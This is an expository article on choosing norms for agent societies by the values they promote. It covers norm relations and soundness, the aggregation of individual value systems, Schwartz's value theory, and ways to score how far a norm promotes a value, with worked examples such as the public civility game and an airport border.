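# Choosing Norms by Their Values and Combining the Value Systems of Many People in Agent Societies

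## Norms, values and value systems in societies of agents

Value-aligned norm selection is the problem of choosing a society's rules so that they serve the values the society ranks highest. The problem comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with groups of autonomous agents, which may be programs, people or a mixture. Such a group forms an agent society when its members' actions affect one another and rules can regulate them, as with drivers and self-driving cars on the same roads, or the citizens of a town. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action under stated conditions. A value, such as safety or fairness, is a criterion by which people judge actions or outcomes better or worse. The members of a society usually disagree about values, so a second problem is to work out what the society's values are before choosing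 norms to fit them.

Researchers who want a single agent to behave well tend to look at how it makes decisions, while for groups they look at norms. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes norms as the traditional means of governing organisations and communities. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) lists several aims that designers of norms for software agents have had, including avoiding conflicts between norms, keeping the rules few and simple, restricting agents as little as possible, and achieving stability. Serramia Amoros's own group added fit with moral values to these aims. That group, centred on the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, has written much of the literature since, which is why the definitions below mostly agree with one another.

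### What a norm contains

Much of this work uses a small scenario called the public civility game. Two agents travel each day from home to work, and one finds garbage blocking its way. It can kick the garbage aside, which is quick but may hurt the other agent, or carry it to a bin and perhaps arrive late.

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, write a norm as a pair ⟨φ, θ(a)⟩. Here φ is the condition that must hold, a is the action the norm regulates, and θ is one of three operators: obligation (the agent must do a), permission (it may) or prohibition (it must not). For the game they consider three candidate norms:

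- if garbage is in front of you, you may kick it aside;
- if garbage is in front of you, you must clean it up;
- if you see garbage anywhere, you must clean it up.

The field has no agreed definition of a norm, and this one is lean. It has no place for a penalty, for instance. An earlier version had an addressee (all passengers, or only visitors) where this one has a condition. More important for what follows, the candidates come from a decision-maker, who is supposed to have drawn them up already and to think each of them beneficial. The method picks from the list and cannot propose anything that is missing from it. (Norms can also emerge among agents with no legislator at all, but that is a different process.)

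### When two norms cannot stand together

Picking the best norms one at a time would be easy if norms were independent of each other. They are not, and Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, set out three relations that get in the way. Their example is border control at an airport, with five candidates:

- n1: all passengers may cross the border;
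- n2: all passengers must register their passport;
- n3: all passengers must fill in a form with their passport details;
- n4: local passengers must fill in the form;
- n5: visitors must fill in the form.

Two norms are exclusive when they are incompatible. An airport cannot let everybody walk through and also make everybody stop to register a passport, so n1 excludes n2, and it excludes n3 for the same reason. Two norms are substitutable when either can replace the other. For example, n2 and n3 are both ways of keeping track of who crosses. One norm generalises another when its scope includes the other's, as n3's scope includes those of n4 and n5.

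Any subset of the candidate norms is a norm system. It is sound if no two of its norms exclude each other and no two are redundant, meaning that they are substitutable or that one is more general than the other. In the civility game, a system that permits kicking the garbage in front of you and requires cleaning it up is unsound because the two norms conflict. A system that requires cleaning up the garbage in front of you and all garbage in sight is also unsound, because the second duty covers the first. Only systems with a single norm are therefore sound in this game. In the airport example, systems with more than one norm can be sound, such as {n2, n4}.

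The set {n1, n4} is also sound, which is a little odd, since it lets everyone cross freely but requires locals to fill in a form. The reason for declaring n1 and n3 incompatible seems to apply just as well to n1 and n4, at least for locals, but nobody listed that pair as exclusive. Soundness depends on the relations the decision-maker has recorded, so a sound system can still contain a conflict that no one recorded.

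### The first formulation: coverage, cost, then values

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had citizen participation in mind. Several European cities had opened their policy-making to proposals from residents, and Madrid's website alone held more than two thousand, too many for officials to check against each other by hand. The first version of the problem was therefore to find the sound norm system that represents as many of the candidate norms as possible, without considering ethics.

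What counts as representing a norm is a choice. If every norm counts as 1, four pairs tie for best at the airport: {n1, n4}, {n1, n5}, {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}. If the count for a norm also includes the norms it generalises, n3 alone counts as 3 and beats all the pairs. The optimisation program adds a condition that is not in the definition of soundness, which is that it may not select all the special cases of a norm at once. Otherwise it could select n4 and n5, which together are equivalent to n3. Even this basic version of the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly, though commercial solvers exist for problems of this form.

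Cost came next, with a budget b that the chosen norms may not exceed, and moral values came last. The full objective adds up three normalised terms for any non-empty norm system Ω:

$$w_r\,\frac{R(\Omega)}{R_{max}} + w_c\left(1-\frac{cost(\Omega)}{b}\right) + w_v\,\frac{U(\Omega)}{U_{max}}, \qquad w_r+w_c+w_v=1$$

R is the coverage, U is the support the norms give to the society's values, and the weights express how much the decision-maker cares about each term. Suppose that values do not count and the other two terms count equally. The budget is 5, n1 costs nothing, n2, n4 and n5 cost 2 each, and n3 costs 5. Suppose also that n1, n2 and n3 each provide one unit of coverage, and the special cases n4 and n5 half a unit each, so that the maximum is 3. Then {n1} scores ½ · ⅓ + ½ · 1, or about 0.67. Adding n4 raises the coverage but uses up money, and the score falls to ½ · ½ + ½ · ⅗ = 0.55.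 So the solver chooses only n1, free crossing. Suppose the authority then decides that an unchecked border would cause trouble with neighbouring countries, and sets the cost of n1 at 6. Then n1 no longer fits the budget and the answer becomes {n2}, so the outcome depends on a figure for political trouble that somebody has to make up.

Now suppose only values count. Norm n1 supports free movement, and the other four support safety. The society prefers free movement, so free movement gets 2 points and safety gets 1. The best systems are {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}, with 3 points each. The society ends up making some travellers fill in forms, even though it puts free movement first, because in this model every norm supports at least one value and no norm can harm any. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that a norm system therefore always has more value support than any smaller system it contains.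 The form presumably slows people down, but the model cannot represent this.

Later versions fixed this by letting a norm promote a value to some degree, with negative degrees representing demotion. This required more information about a value than its name.

### What a value is, and two kinds of value system

Osman complains that values in AI research are mostly labels, such as "fairness", with no formal account of what they mean. Researchers can take labels from established vocabularies, the best known being Schwartz's theory of basic values, but a label is not enough to determine whether kicking garbage is fair. To give such an account, Serramia and colleagues define a value by the approval that actions receive under it. Each action gets two scores between −1 and 1, one for doing it and one for not doing it. Under civility, cleaning up the garbage in front of you gets 0.8 and leaving it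 there gets 0, since it is not your garbage. Under timeliness, cleaning up gets −0.5 and leaving it gets 0.5.

*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) uses the example of someone who comes upon a road accident to show why not acting needs its own number. Under benevolence, helping is good and driving past is bad, and a score only for helping would leave out the second judgement. The only restriction is that the two numbers may not both be positive or both negative, because under a single value an action cannot be praiseworthy both to do and to skip.

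A value system, in its simplest form, is a set of values with a ranking over them. In the civility game, civility could rank first and timeliness second. An emergency service might reverse the two, and Serramia Amoros points out that a different norm would then suit it better. The 2017 model required a strict order with no ties. The later ranking allows ties but still requires that any two values be comparable, because otherwise the method would have to make arbitrary assumptions about the missing pairs. This is a reasonable requirement for an engineer, but by definition it excludes a person who cannot say whether liberty matters more than safety and also denies that they matter equally.

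The plain form has another limit: it treats the meaning of each value as common property. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, argue that this is often false. At a funeral, they note, Western mourners show respect by wearing black, while Asian cultures favour white. The two groups may care about respect equally and still judge the same clothes in opposite ways. Their richer value system has four parts:

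1. the values relevant to the situation;
2. the alternatives (actions or policies) to choose between;
3. the person's interpretation of each value, meaning how far they think each alternative promotes or demotes it;
4. the person's preferences over the values.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also tie a value system to a context, since a person who normally puts freedom above safety may put safety first in a pandemic.

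Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, express the same idea in a form that is easy to calculate with. A value system is (V, A, X, Ω), where V is the set of values, A is the set of alternatives, X is a table that scores each alternative under each value, and Ω (here not a norm system) is a list of positive weights on the values that add up to 1. In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and score both from 1 to 7 under power, tradition and safety. The second friend gives the car 6 for power because a driver decides where to go, 3 for tradition because he is used to carpooling, and 3 for safety because he thinks he drives badly. He gives car sharing 2, 5 and 5. His weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If he takes the weighted average, car sharing wins by 4.4 to 3.6. If he swapped the weights on power and safety,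 the car would win by 4.8 to 3.2.

The first and fourth friends are harder to reconcile. One gives the car 7 and car sharing 1 under every value, and the other does the reverse. A weighted average of sevens is always seven, so changing how much importance either friend gives to power, tradition or safety would not bring them to the same choice. Their disagreement comes entirely from how they interpret the values, and a survey that asked them only to rank the three values would not detect it.

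*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring value systems from observed choices, does not adopt the richer form. It assumes that a society can settle on one acceptable meaning for each value, and lets only the preferences differ from agent to agent. This makes the results comparable, because two people's value systems can differ only in their preferences among values that mean the same thing to both. The assumption is plainly wrong for the first and fourth friends, but it may do almost no harm for people whose interpretations vary only a little.

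### Two problems and the chain between them

The first problem is to find the sound norm system that best fits a given value system, where the candidate norms and the relations between them are also given. Serramia and colleagues explicitly assume that the value system is known.

The second problem is to obtain a shared value system. Abia and colleagues describe the task as a function that takes the value systems of n agents and returns one. This resembles voting, and ordinary methods for combining rankings could in principle be enough if everyone meant the same thing by each value. They are not enough when people interpret values differently. Suppose two people both rank security first, but one takes it to mean widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. Any sensible consensus will also put security first, but it must include some merged view of guns, which may be one that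 neither of them holds. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore divide the population into groups, each with an agreement its members can accept, instead of seeking a single agreement for everyone.

If officials simply let people vote on the proposals, most of the population may not take part. Abia and colleagues give the example of the participatory budget of Paris, in which residents propose and choose public projects. It is considered one of the most successful of its kind, yet it drew only 137,622 participants in 2023, about 6.5% of the city's population. A value system that represents the whole population could correct for the absence of the other 93.5%, provided that someone can estimate it from a less skewed sample.

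Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues divide the second problem into three steps in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*. These steps are the first three rows below, and the last two rows belong to norm selection.

| Step | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Identify values | What people say and do | A list of values relevant to the decision |
| Estimate value systems | Each person's choices and stated reasons | One value system per person |
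| Combine them | All the individual value systems | One consensus, or several |
| Score the norms | Candidate norms and a value system | How far each norm promotes each value |
| Choose | Scores and norm relations | A sound norm system |

The steps do not yet fit together as well as the table suggests. In the model that Lera-Leri and colleagues apply to survey data on European countries, the interpretation of a value covers only performing an action. The norm scores of Serramia and colleagues also require a number for not performing it, so anyone who wants to compute these scores from that model's consensus has to find or assume those numbers.

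## Schwartz's theory of basic values and other value vocabularies

A designer who needs a list of values for an agent society can write a new one or borrow one that psychologists have already tested. Cross-cultural research most often uses the list by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found it in 34 articles, compared with 10 for Moral Foundations Theory, a rival described below.

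### What Schwartz counts as a value

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. They are beliefs tied to emotion, and each person ranks them. Because values hold across situations, they differ from norms and attitudes, which concern particular actions or objects. Serramia and colleagues instead begin their definition with particular actions.

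Schwartz derives ten basic values from three things every human group has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of the group. Conformity is one of the ten, for example, because people who never restrained their impulses could not live together for long.

| Value | Goal | Group | Refined values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought; action |
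| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Personal; societal |
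| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one regularly deals with | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

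Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but Schwartz reports one reasonable attempt to test its completeness. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey had missed. The new items correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh value appeared.

### Neighbours and opposites

Schwartz's more ambitious claim is that the ten values form a circle, with values that people can easily pursue together side by side and values that clash far apart. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for example, because someone who pursues personal success will often get in the way of people who need his help. Achievement is compatible with power because success also tends to bring authority over others. The circle follows the order of the table, with the last value, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Two axes summarise the conflicts in the circle,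 one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

This claim is testable because it predicts a pattern of correlations across all the values. If voting for the left correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the correlations for the other values should fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and also said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who valued hedonism and universalism tended to agree, and people who valued conformity and tradition tended to disagree, which fits the circle fairly well. Schwartz cites evidence for the structure from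 samples in 67 nations. People in these samples differ a lot in which values they put first, but the same oppositions seem to organise their priorities.

Schwartz compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours, and wrote in 1992 that his way of dividing it was arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen values. One reason for the finer division came from research on immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. People who cared about the stability of society were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not predict this view. A single score for "security" would have combined these two concerns.

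They tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them students. After dropping nine of the 57 questions, they could distinguish all nineteen values statistically. Most of the predicted order also held, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, although the tolerance part of universalism kept its predicted position in three. They also warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values directly opposite each other on the diagram are not necessarily the pair that conflicts most. Both points matter for software that represents the circle as a set of distances.

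### Measuring what people put first

Researchers mainly use two questionnaires to measure Schwartz's values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate abstract values, each with a short gloss. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of a person and rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature", an item for universalism–nature. Respondents to the portraits never have to say what their values are, which probably helps those who have not thought about them.

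Researchers then subtract each respondent's average from each of their answers. Suppose one person gives universalism 6, security 5 and power 4, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both have +1, 0 and −1. The second person may just be more reluctant to call anyone similar to himself, and centring removes the effect of that reluctance. It also removes any real difference between someone who cares a great deal about everything and someone who cares about little.

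A negative centred score means that a value matters less to a person than their other values do, not that the person opposes it. It is also unrelated to the negative numbers that stand for demotion in norm selection. Centred scores cannot serve directly as weights in the model of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, where weights must be positive and add up to 1. Dividing each raw answer by the person's total gives valid weights, but it brings back the differences in how people use the rating scale that centring removed. The first respondent gets weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 and the second gets 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, although their centred priorities are identical.

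Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested how well a revised version of the questionnaire works across cultures by giving it to 53,472 people in 32 languages. It reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that a Chinese version consistently measured all 19 values among 9,590 people.

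The short version in the European Social Survey does worse. It has only 21 questions for ten values, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier studies could separate only seven values in the survey's data and had to merge some neighbouring ones. Those studies also failed to establish scalar invariance, which requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer in every country. Without it, a higher average for security in one country than in another may reflect differences in how people answer questions rather than in how much they value security. Correlations within a country are more reliable than rankings of countries, which matters when combining national averages into a consensus.

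### What a designer gets, and what is missing

Schwartz's theory gives a designer a list of values that has held up to testing in many languages, ready-made survey data, and a map of which values people tend to find hard to pursue together. (The European Values Study, which some norm-selection research uses, is a separate survey.) The data also show where people are likely to disagree. In the samples of Schwartz and colleagues that used the six-point scale, benevolence–caring had the highest average, 5.41, with a standard deviation of only 0.60. Power–resources, meaning control over wealth and material things, had an average of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 1.22. A method for combining value systems therefore has much more disagreement to resolve about power–resources than about benevolence–caring.

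The theory describes what people care about, not what is right. Power is on the list because people pursue it. Alverson tells students in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* that not all values are moral ones. If a town's residents rank power first, norm selection will favor norms that promote power, and a designer who objects will need grounds from outside Schwartz's theory.

The other gap is that a person's ranking of values does not supply the action scores that the method of Serramia and colleagues needs, because values by definition apply across situations. Survey correlations like those on gay rights help only a little, because even if people who rank tradition highly tend to oppose a policy, an individual may oppose it for other reasons, or rank tradition first and support it.

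Value priorities can also change, which complicates treating them as a fixed input. Schwartz reports that people usually adapt their values to their circumstances, so those whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction. By contrast, people care more about power and security when they lack them. Norms are part of people's circumstances, so a norm system that makes a town safe could reduce the weight on security that justified it.

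### The circle and the weighted sum

Most methods in this field give each value its own weight, multiply it by how far a norm promotes the value, and add up the results. This formula lets a person give high weights to both power and universalism and low weights to the values next to them on Schwartz's circle. Schwartz's theory implies that such a person should be unusual, so it might seem that either the circle or the formula is wrong.

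I don't think the conflict is that serious, since the circle describes people's motives and the formula evaluates norms. For example, a norm that obliges a town to offer free evening classes promotes both achievement and universalism, which are on opposite sides of the circle, and a weighted sum rightly counts both. A penalty for combining opposites would lower the norm's score for no good reason. If a norm promotes one value but harms another, its promotion scores already include the harm, so the penalty would count it twice.

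The main difficulty is choosing how many values to weight. Suppose a designer with no data gives all ten values equal weight, so that universalism counts as much as stimulation. If the designer switches to the refined list and again weights every value equally, universalism counts three times as much as stimulation because it now has three entries, even though no one's values have changed. Since Schwartz regards the divisions between values as arbitrary, a result that depends on them is hard to defend. One remedy is to fix the weights of the four groups first, then divide each group's weight among its values.

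The measured correlations also suggest that treating weights as independent is acceptable for some pairs of values but not for others. Across the 171 pairs of refined values, Schwartz and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.23 and none above 0.80. Even close neighbours are therefore distinct, but a person's weight on one value gives some information about their weights on the others. This makes the circle more useful for estimating weights or flagging an odd set of answers than for scoring norms.

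Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, built the circle into an automated decision of another kind, which is to label sentences with the values they express. They put the nineteen values at equal intervals around a circle and defined the distance between values i and j as

$$d(v_i,v_j)=\tfrac{2}{19}\min(|i-j|,\,19-|i-j|)$$

An ordinary classifier first gives each value a score, which is positive if the evidence passes a threshold. A second program then chooses the set of labels with the highest total. It adds as much as 0.1 for a pair of values within two steps of each other, subtracts 0.2 for a pair at least eight steps apart, and subtracts 0.02 for every label after the first. For example, a sentence might score 0.6 for self-direction–action and 0.1 for conformity–rules, which are nine steps apart. The classifier alone would assign both labels. With the adjustments, the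 pair totals 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.48, less than the 0.6 for self-direction alone, so the program drops conformity. If conformity had scored 0.3, the program would have kept both.

This made the sets of labels more consistent with the circle, and the improvement disappeared when Yeste and Rosso shuffled the order of the values or replaced the circle with data on which labels occur together. Accuracy stayed level, but they had chosen the settings to keep it level. Using the circle during training instead brought small gains, no larger than those from a random order. The improvement in consistency is limited evidence because it was measured against the same circle the program used. It shows that software can fit labels to Schwartz's structure without losing accuracy, but leaves open whether this makes the labels more correct. Only about 6% of the test sentences expressed more than one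 value.

### Lists made for one decision

General values can be too broad to guide a specific decision. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues suggest in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that someone deciding on green energy will find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. Their method, Axies, produces a list of values for a single context from what people have written about it.

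Each annotator first works alone, reading opinions and noting the values behind them. Software picks each new opinion to be as different as possible from those the annotator has already read, so nobody has to read tens of thousands. The annotators then meet, combine their lists, and compare the values two at a time, starting with the most similar pair and merging or rewording values where needed.

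Liscio and colleagues tried this with six researchers in two groups of three. They used 59,461 Dutch opinions on lifting COVID-19 measures and 3,221 on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Individual reading took just over an hour on average, and each group discussion took about two hours. The COVID lists included mental health, economic security and autonomy. Two graduate students with a policy background then rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker, without knowing which list it came from. In addition, 72 crowd workers judged the lists and used them to label 100 opinions per context.

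The policy raters found the context-specific values more useful than Schwartz's in both contexts, especially energy. Crowd workers also applied the context-specific values more often and agreed more about where they applied, while their agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average. However, Schwartz's values scored higher on clarity than the energy values and about the same as the COVID values. The crowd workers also gave Schwartz's circle some incidental support, since they could hardly tell conformity from tradition but gave self-direction and conformity the top score for distinctness.

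The two groups' lists for the same context differed, though every value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other. Some entries, such as "feasibility", "inevitability" and "technical reliability", look more like considerations about a policy than goals that guide anyone's life, which may be part of why they were useful to policy raters. The study was small, and the annotators and policy raters were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands.

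There is a fairly strong case for using a context-specific list of values in norm selection, because someone has to score every norm under every value, and people who cannot agree where "universalism" applies will not agree on the scores. However, such a list has no survey data behind it and no circular model of how its values relate, and its weights don't carry over to other contexts. A designer could use Schwartz's list to compare people across contexts and a specific one to score the norms, but would then need to map one onto the other, and the overlaps that Liscio and colleagues measured were mostly weak.

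### Moral foundations and national cultures

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed Moral Foundations Theory, which is narrower than Schwartz's theory. Its foundations are moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It suits questions about what people condemn, but leaves out pleasure and personal success, which norms also affect. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that much early computing work on moral language used Moral Foundations Theory, and that the values on Schwartz's longer list are harder to detect in text because many of them are rare. In Yeste and Rosso's data, humility appears in 0.24% of sentences.

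Geert Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power), describe national cultures. They can help a designer see that norms from one country may fit badly in another. They are unsuited to studying disagreement within a country, because a national score does not show any one citizen's value system. Liscio and colleagues compared their lists only with Schwartz's and note that data comparing the general lists are sparse, so the choice among the general lists rests more on fit and convenience than on evidence that one is better.

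### Language models and the circle

Researchers have also given value questionnaires to language models. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and away from power and achievement. *Value Portrait* (2025), which covers 44 models, found that most put benevolence, security and self-direction first, probably because of safety training. The people in the 2012 study also put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, so a model could match their priorities just by giving agreeable answers. To reproduce Schwartz's structure, its scores for different values would have to correlate in the pattern his theory predicts.

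There is partial evidence that they do. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors from language models and correlated them with the models' scores on Schwartz's ten values. The risk-taking factor correlated at about 0.6 with self-direction and stimulation, −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity, which matches Schwartz's axis from openness to conservation. The evidence for the other axis was weaker. Social responsibility correlated with benevolence (0.65) and somewhat negatively with power (−0.35), but had no relation to achievement.

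*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) instead examined the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to each value. It compared the directions when the model expresses a value unprompted and when it does so on instruction, and separated what the two cases share from what differs. The shared part arranged the ten values much as Schwartz's circle does, with two dimensions capturing 72.5% of the variation, while the differences showed no circular arrangement.

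Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements, with only eight allowed in the top category so that nobody could endorse everything. They then compared which statements lay close together for the people and for each model. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.18, the highest of any model at the more deterministic setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time but scored −0.03, so consistency was not evidence that a model resembled the people. Two Qwen models repeated their rankings so exactly that the researchers could not compute which statements lay close together.

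These low scores are not direct evidence against Schwartz's circle in the models. Zheng and colleagues used his theory to write the statements, but they scored the models against the pattern found among the 35 participants. That pattern came from differences between people, while each model's came from differences between ten runs of the same model, which may be little more than noise. A fairer test would compare a population of people with a population of models, or with one model answering on behalf of many different people.

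## Measuring how far a norm promotes a value

Choosing norms by their values requires a number for each pair of norm and value. The 2017 model of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues recorded only whether a norm supports a value. Researchers have since measured the degree of support in two ways, starting either from how good or bad the regulated action is under the value or from the states of the world that the norm leads to.

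### Judging the action

For an action a and a value v, Serramia and colleagues write α⁺(a) for the score of doing a and α⁻(a) for the score of not doing it. The two scores may not share a sign, so α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0.

These scores apply to actions, but a norm obliges, permits or prohibits an action. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) distinguishes evaluative categories, such as good and bad, from deontic ones, such as right, wrong, "ought" and "may". A promotion function is a rule for getting from the evaluative scores to a score for a norm. Serramia and colleagues require that it return a number between −1 and 1 and meet these conditions:

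- It depends only on the operator (obligation, permission or prohibition) and the action's two scores.
- Obliging and permitting the same action never have opposite signs, and prohibiting it never has the same sign as either.
- If both scores are 0, every norm about the action scores 0.
- If the action is good to do, obliging or permitting it cannot demote the value, and prohibiting it cannot promote the value.
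- If the action is bad to do, the reverse holds, and obliging it is at least as bad as permitting it.

Many functions meet these conditions. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

$$
\pi(v,n)=\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } a\\[2ex]
\gamma\cdot\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ permits } a\\[2ex]
-\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } a
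\end{cases}
$$

The decision-maker picks γ between 0 and 1. An obligation gets the top score of 1 only if the action is wholly good to do and wholly bad to skip. The scores for the public civility game with γ = 1 are as follows.

| Norm | Value | Doing it | Skipping it | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up garbage in the way | Civility | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| | Timeliness | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
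| Must clean up all garbage in sight | Civility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Timeliness | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| May kick garbage aside | Civility | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| | Timeliness | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For example, the duty to clean up garbage that is in the way scores (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 on civility and (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 on timeliness.

The scores for skipping an action matter as much as the scores for doing it, although they are harder to judge intuitively. Cleaning up everything in sight has the highest possible civility score, but the duty to do it gets only 0.5 because walking past someone else's garbage counts as neutral. If walking past counted as −1, the duty would get 1. Serramia and colleagues weight civility twice as heavily as timeliness, and with those weights this change would move the duty from second place to first.

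The formula is also less strict than the ethical tradition behind it. Serramia and colleagues report that ethicists typically hold that an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to do and bad to skip. Neither duty to clean up meets this test for civility, since skipping is neutral in both cases, but the linear function counts both as partly promoting it.

Serramia and colleagues recommend a small γ for decision-makers who prefer obligations and prohibitions to permissions. However, a small γ also makes harmful permissions look less harmful. With γ = 0.5, permission to kick garbage aside scores −0.5 on civility instead of −1, and with γ = 0 it scores 0.

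### Getting the scores from a survey

The numbers in the civility game are made up for illustration. For a more realistic example, Serramia and colleagues used the 2017 European Values Study to judge actions under two values, religion and permissiveness. An action's judgement under religion is the average answer of people who called religion important, and its judgement under permissiveness is the average answer of everyone else. An answer x on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) becomes −(x − 3)/2. For adoption by homosexual couples, this gives 0.44 for religious Swedes and −0.64 for religious Albanians.

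This is better than guessing, but the data do not quite fit the purpose. The survey question was whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and someone could say yes and still oppose adoption by them, or say no and tolerate it. Religious people may also hold these views for reasons other than religion, as with the survey correlations on gay rights.

The survey had no questions about skipping an action, so Serramia and colleagues assumed that α⁻ = −α⁺. They say that setting α⁻ to 0 instead would make no significant difference here, which is right because it would halve every score and leave their order unchanged. The choice would matter if skipping were neutral for some actions and bad for others, as in the civility game.

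### Judging the consequences

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, objected that earlier work by Serramia's group took the degree of support between norms and values as given. They define a value as a preference over states of the world. Prf(s, s′) measures, from −1 to 1, how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s under that value. For instance, someone who values gender equality prefers a state in which women and men earn the same.

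A norm changes where actions lead. Without a tax, payday takes a worker from x euros to x plus her salary, and with a 20% tax it takes her to x plus 0.8 of her salary. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference over all the steps that can occur once the norm is in force:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}_v(s_{d-1},s_d)}{\sum_{p}|p|}$$

Here p runs over the possible paths, meaning sequences of steps from state to state, and |p| is the number of steps in a path. If there are too many paths to list, a program can sample some at random.

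Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. They compare how far three norms promote equality: no tax, a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one third. In one version of this value, the inequality of a state is the gap between the players' total gains divided by the larger total, and Prf is the inequality before a step minus the inequality after it.

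Suppose both players cooperated in the first round. In the second round player A cooperates again, and player B is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

- **No tax:** the players have 6 each and move to 12 each or to 6 and 15. The inequality stays at 0 or rises to 9/15 = 0.6, so the average preference is −0.30.
- **Progressive tax:** they have 3 each and move to 6 each or to 3 and 7. The inequality stays at 0 or rises to 4/7, about 0.57, so the average is about −0.29.
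- **Flat tax:** they have 4 each and move to 8 each or to 4 and 10. The average is −0.30 again, because a flat tax shrinks both totals in proportion.

All three norms score below zero because B's defection creates inequality whatever the tax. Sierra and colleagues subtract one norm's alignment from another's to isolate what a norm contributes. The progressive tax scores about 0.01 higher than no tax, and the flat tax ties with it. They found the same order when they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds with A always cooperating and B choosing at random. Under two milder versions of equality, which also consider a player's own gain, the three norms tied in most cases.

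*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies nearly the same formula to a self-driving car. A norm of always driving slowly scores 0 on safety because the car starts out safe and stays safe. A norm of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22, although the published figures are not enough to reproduce that number. It is sensible that always driving slowly scores higher, but the 0 is uninformative without a comparison, since a car that started out unsafe and stayed unsafe would also score 0.

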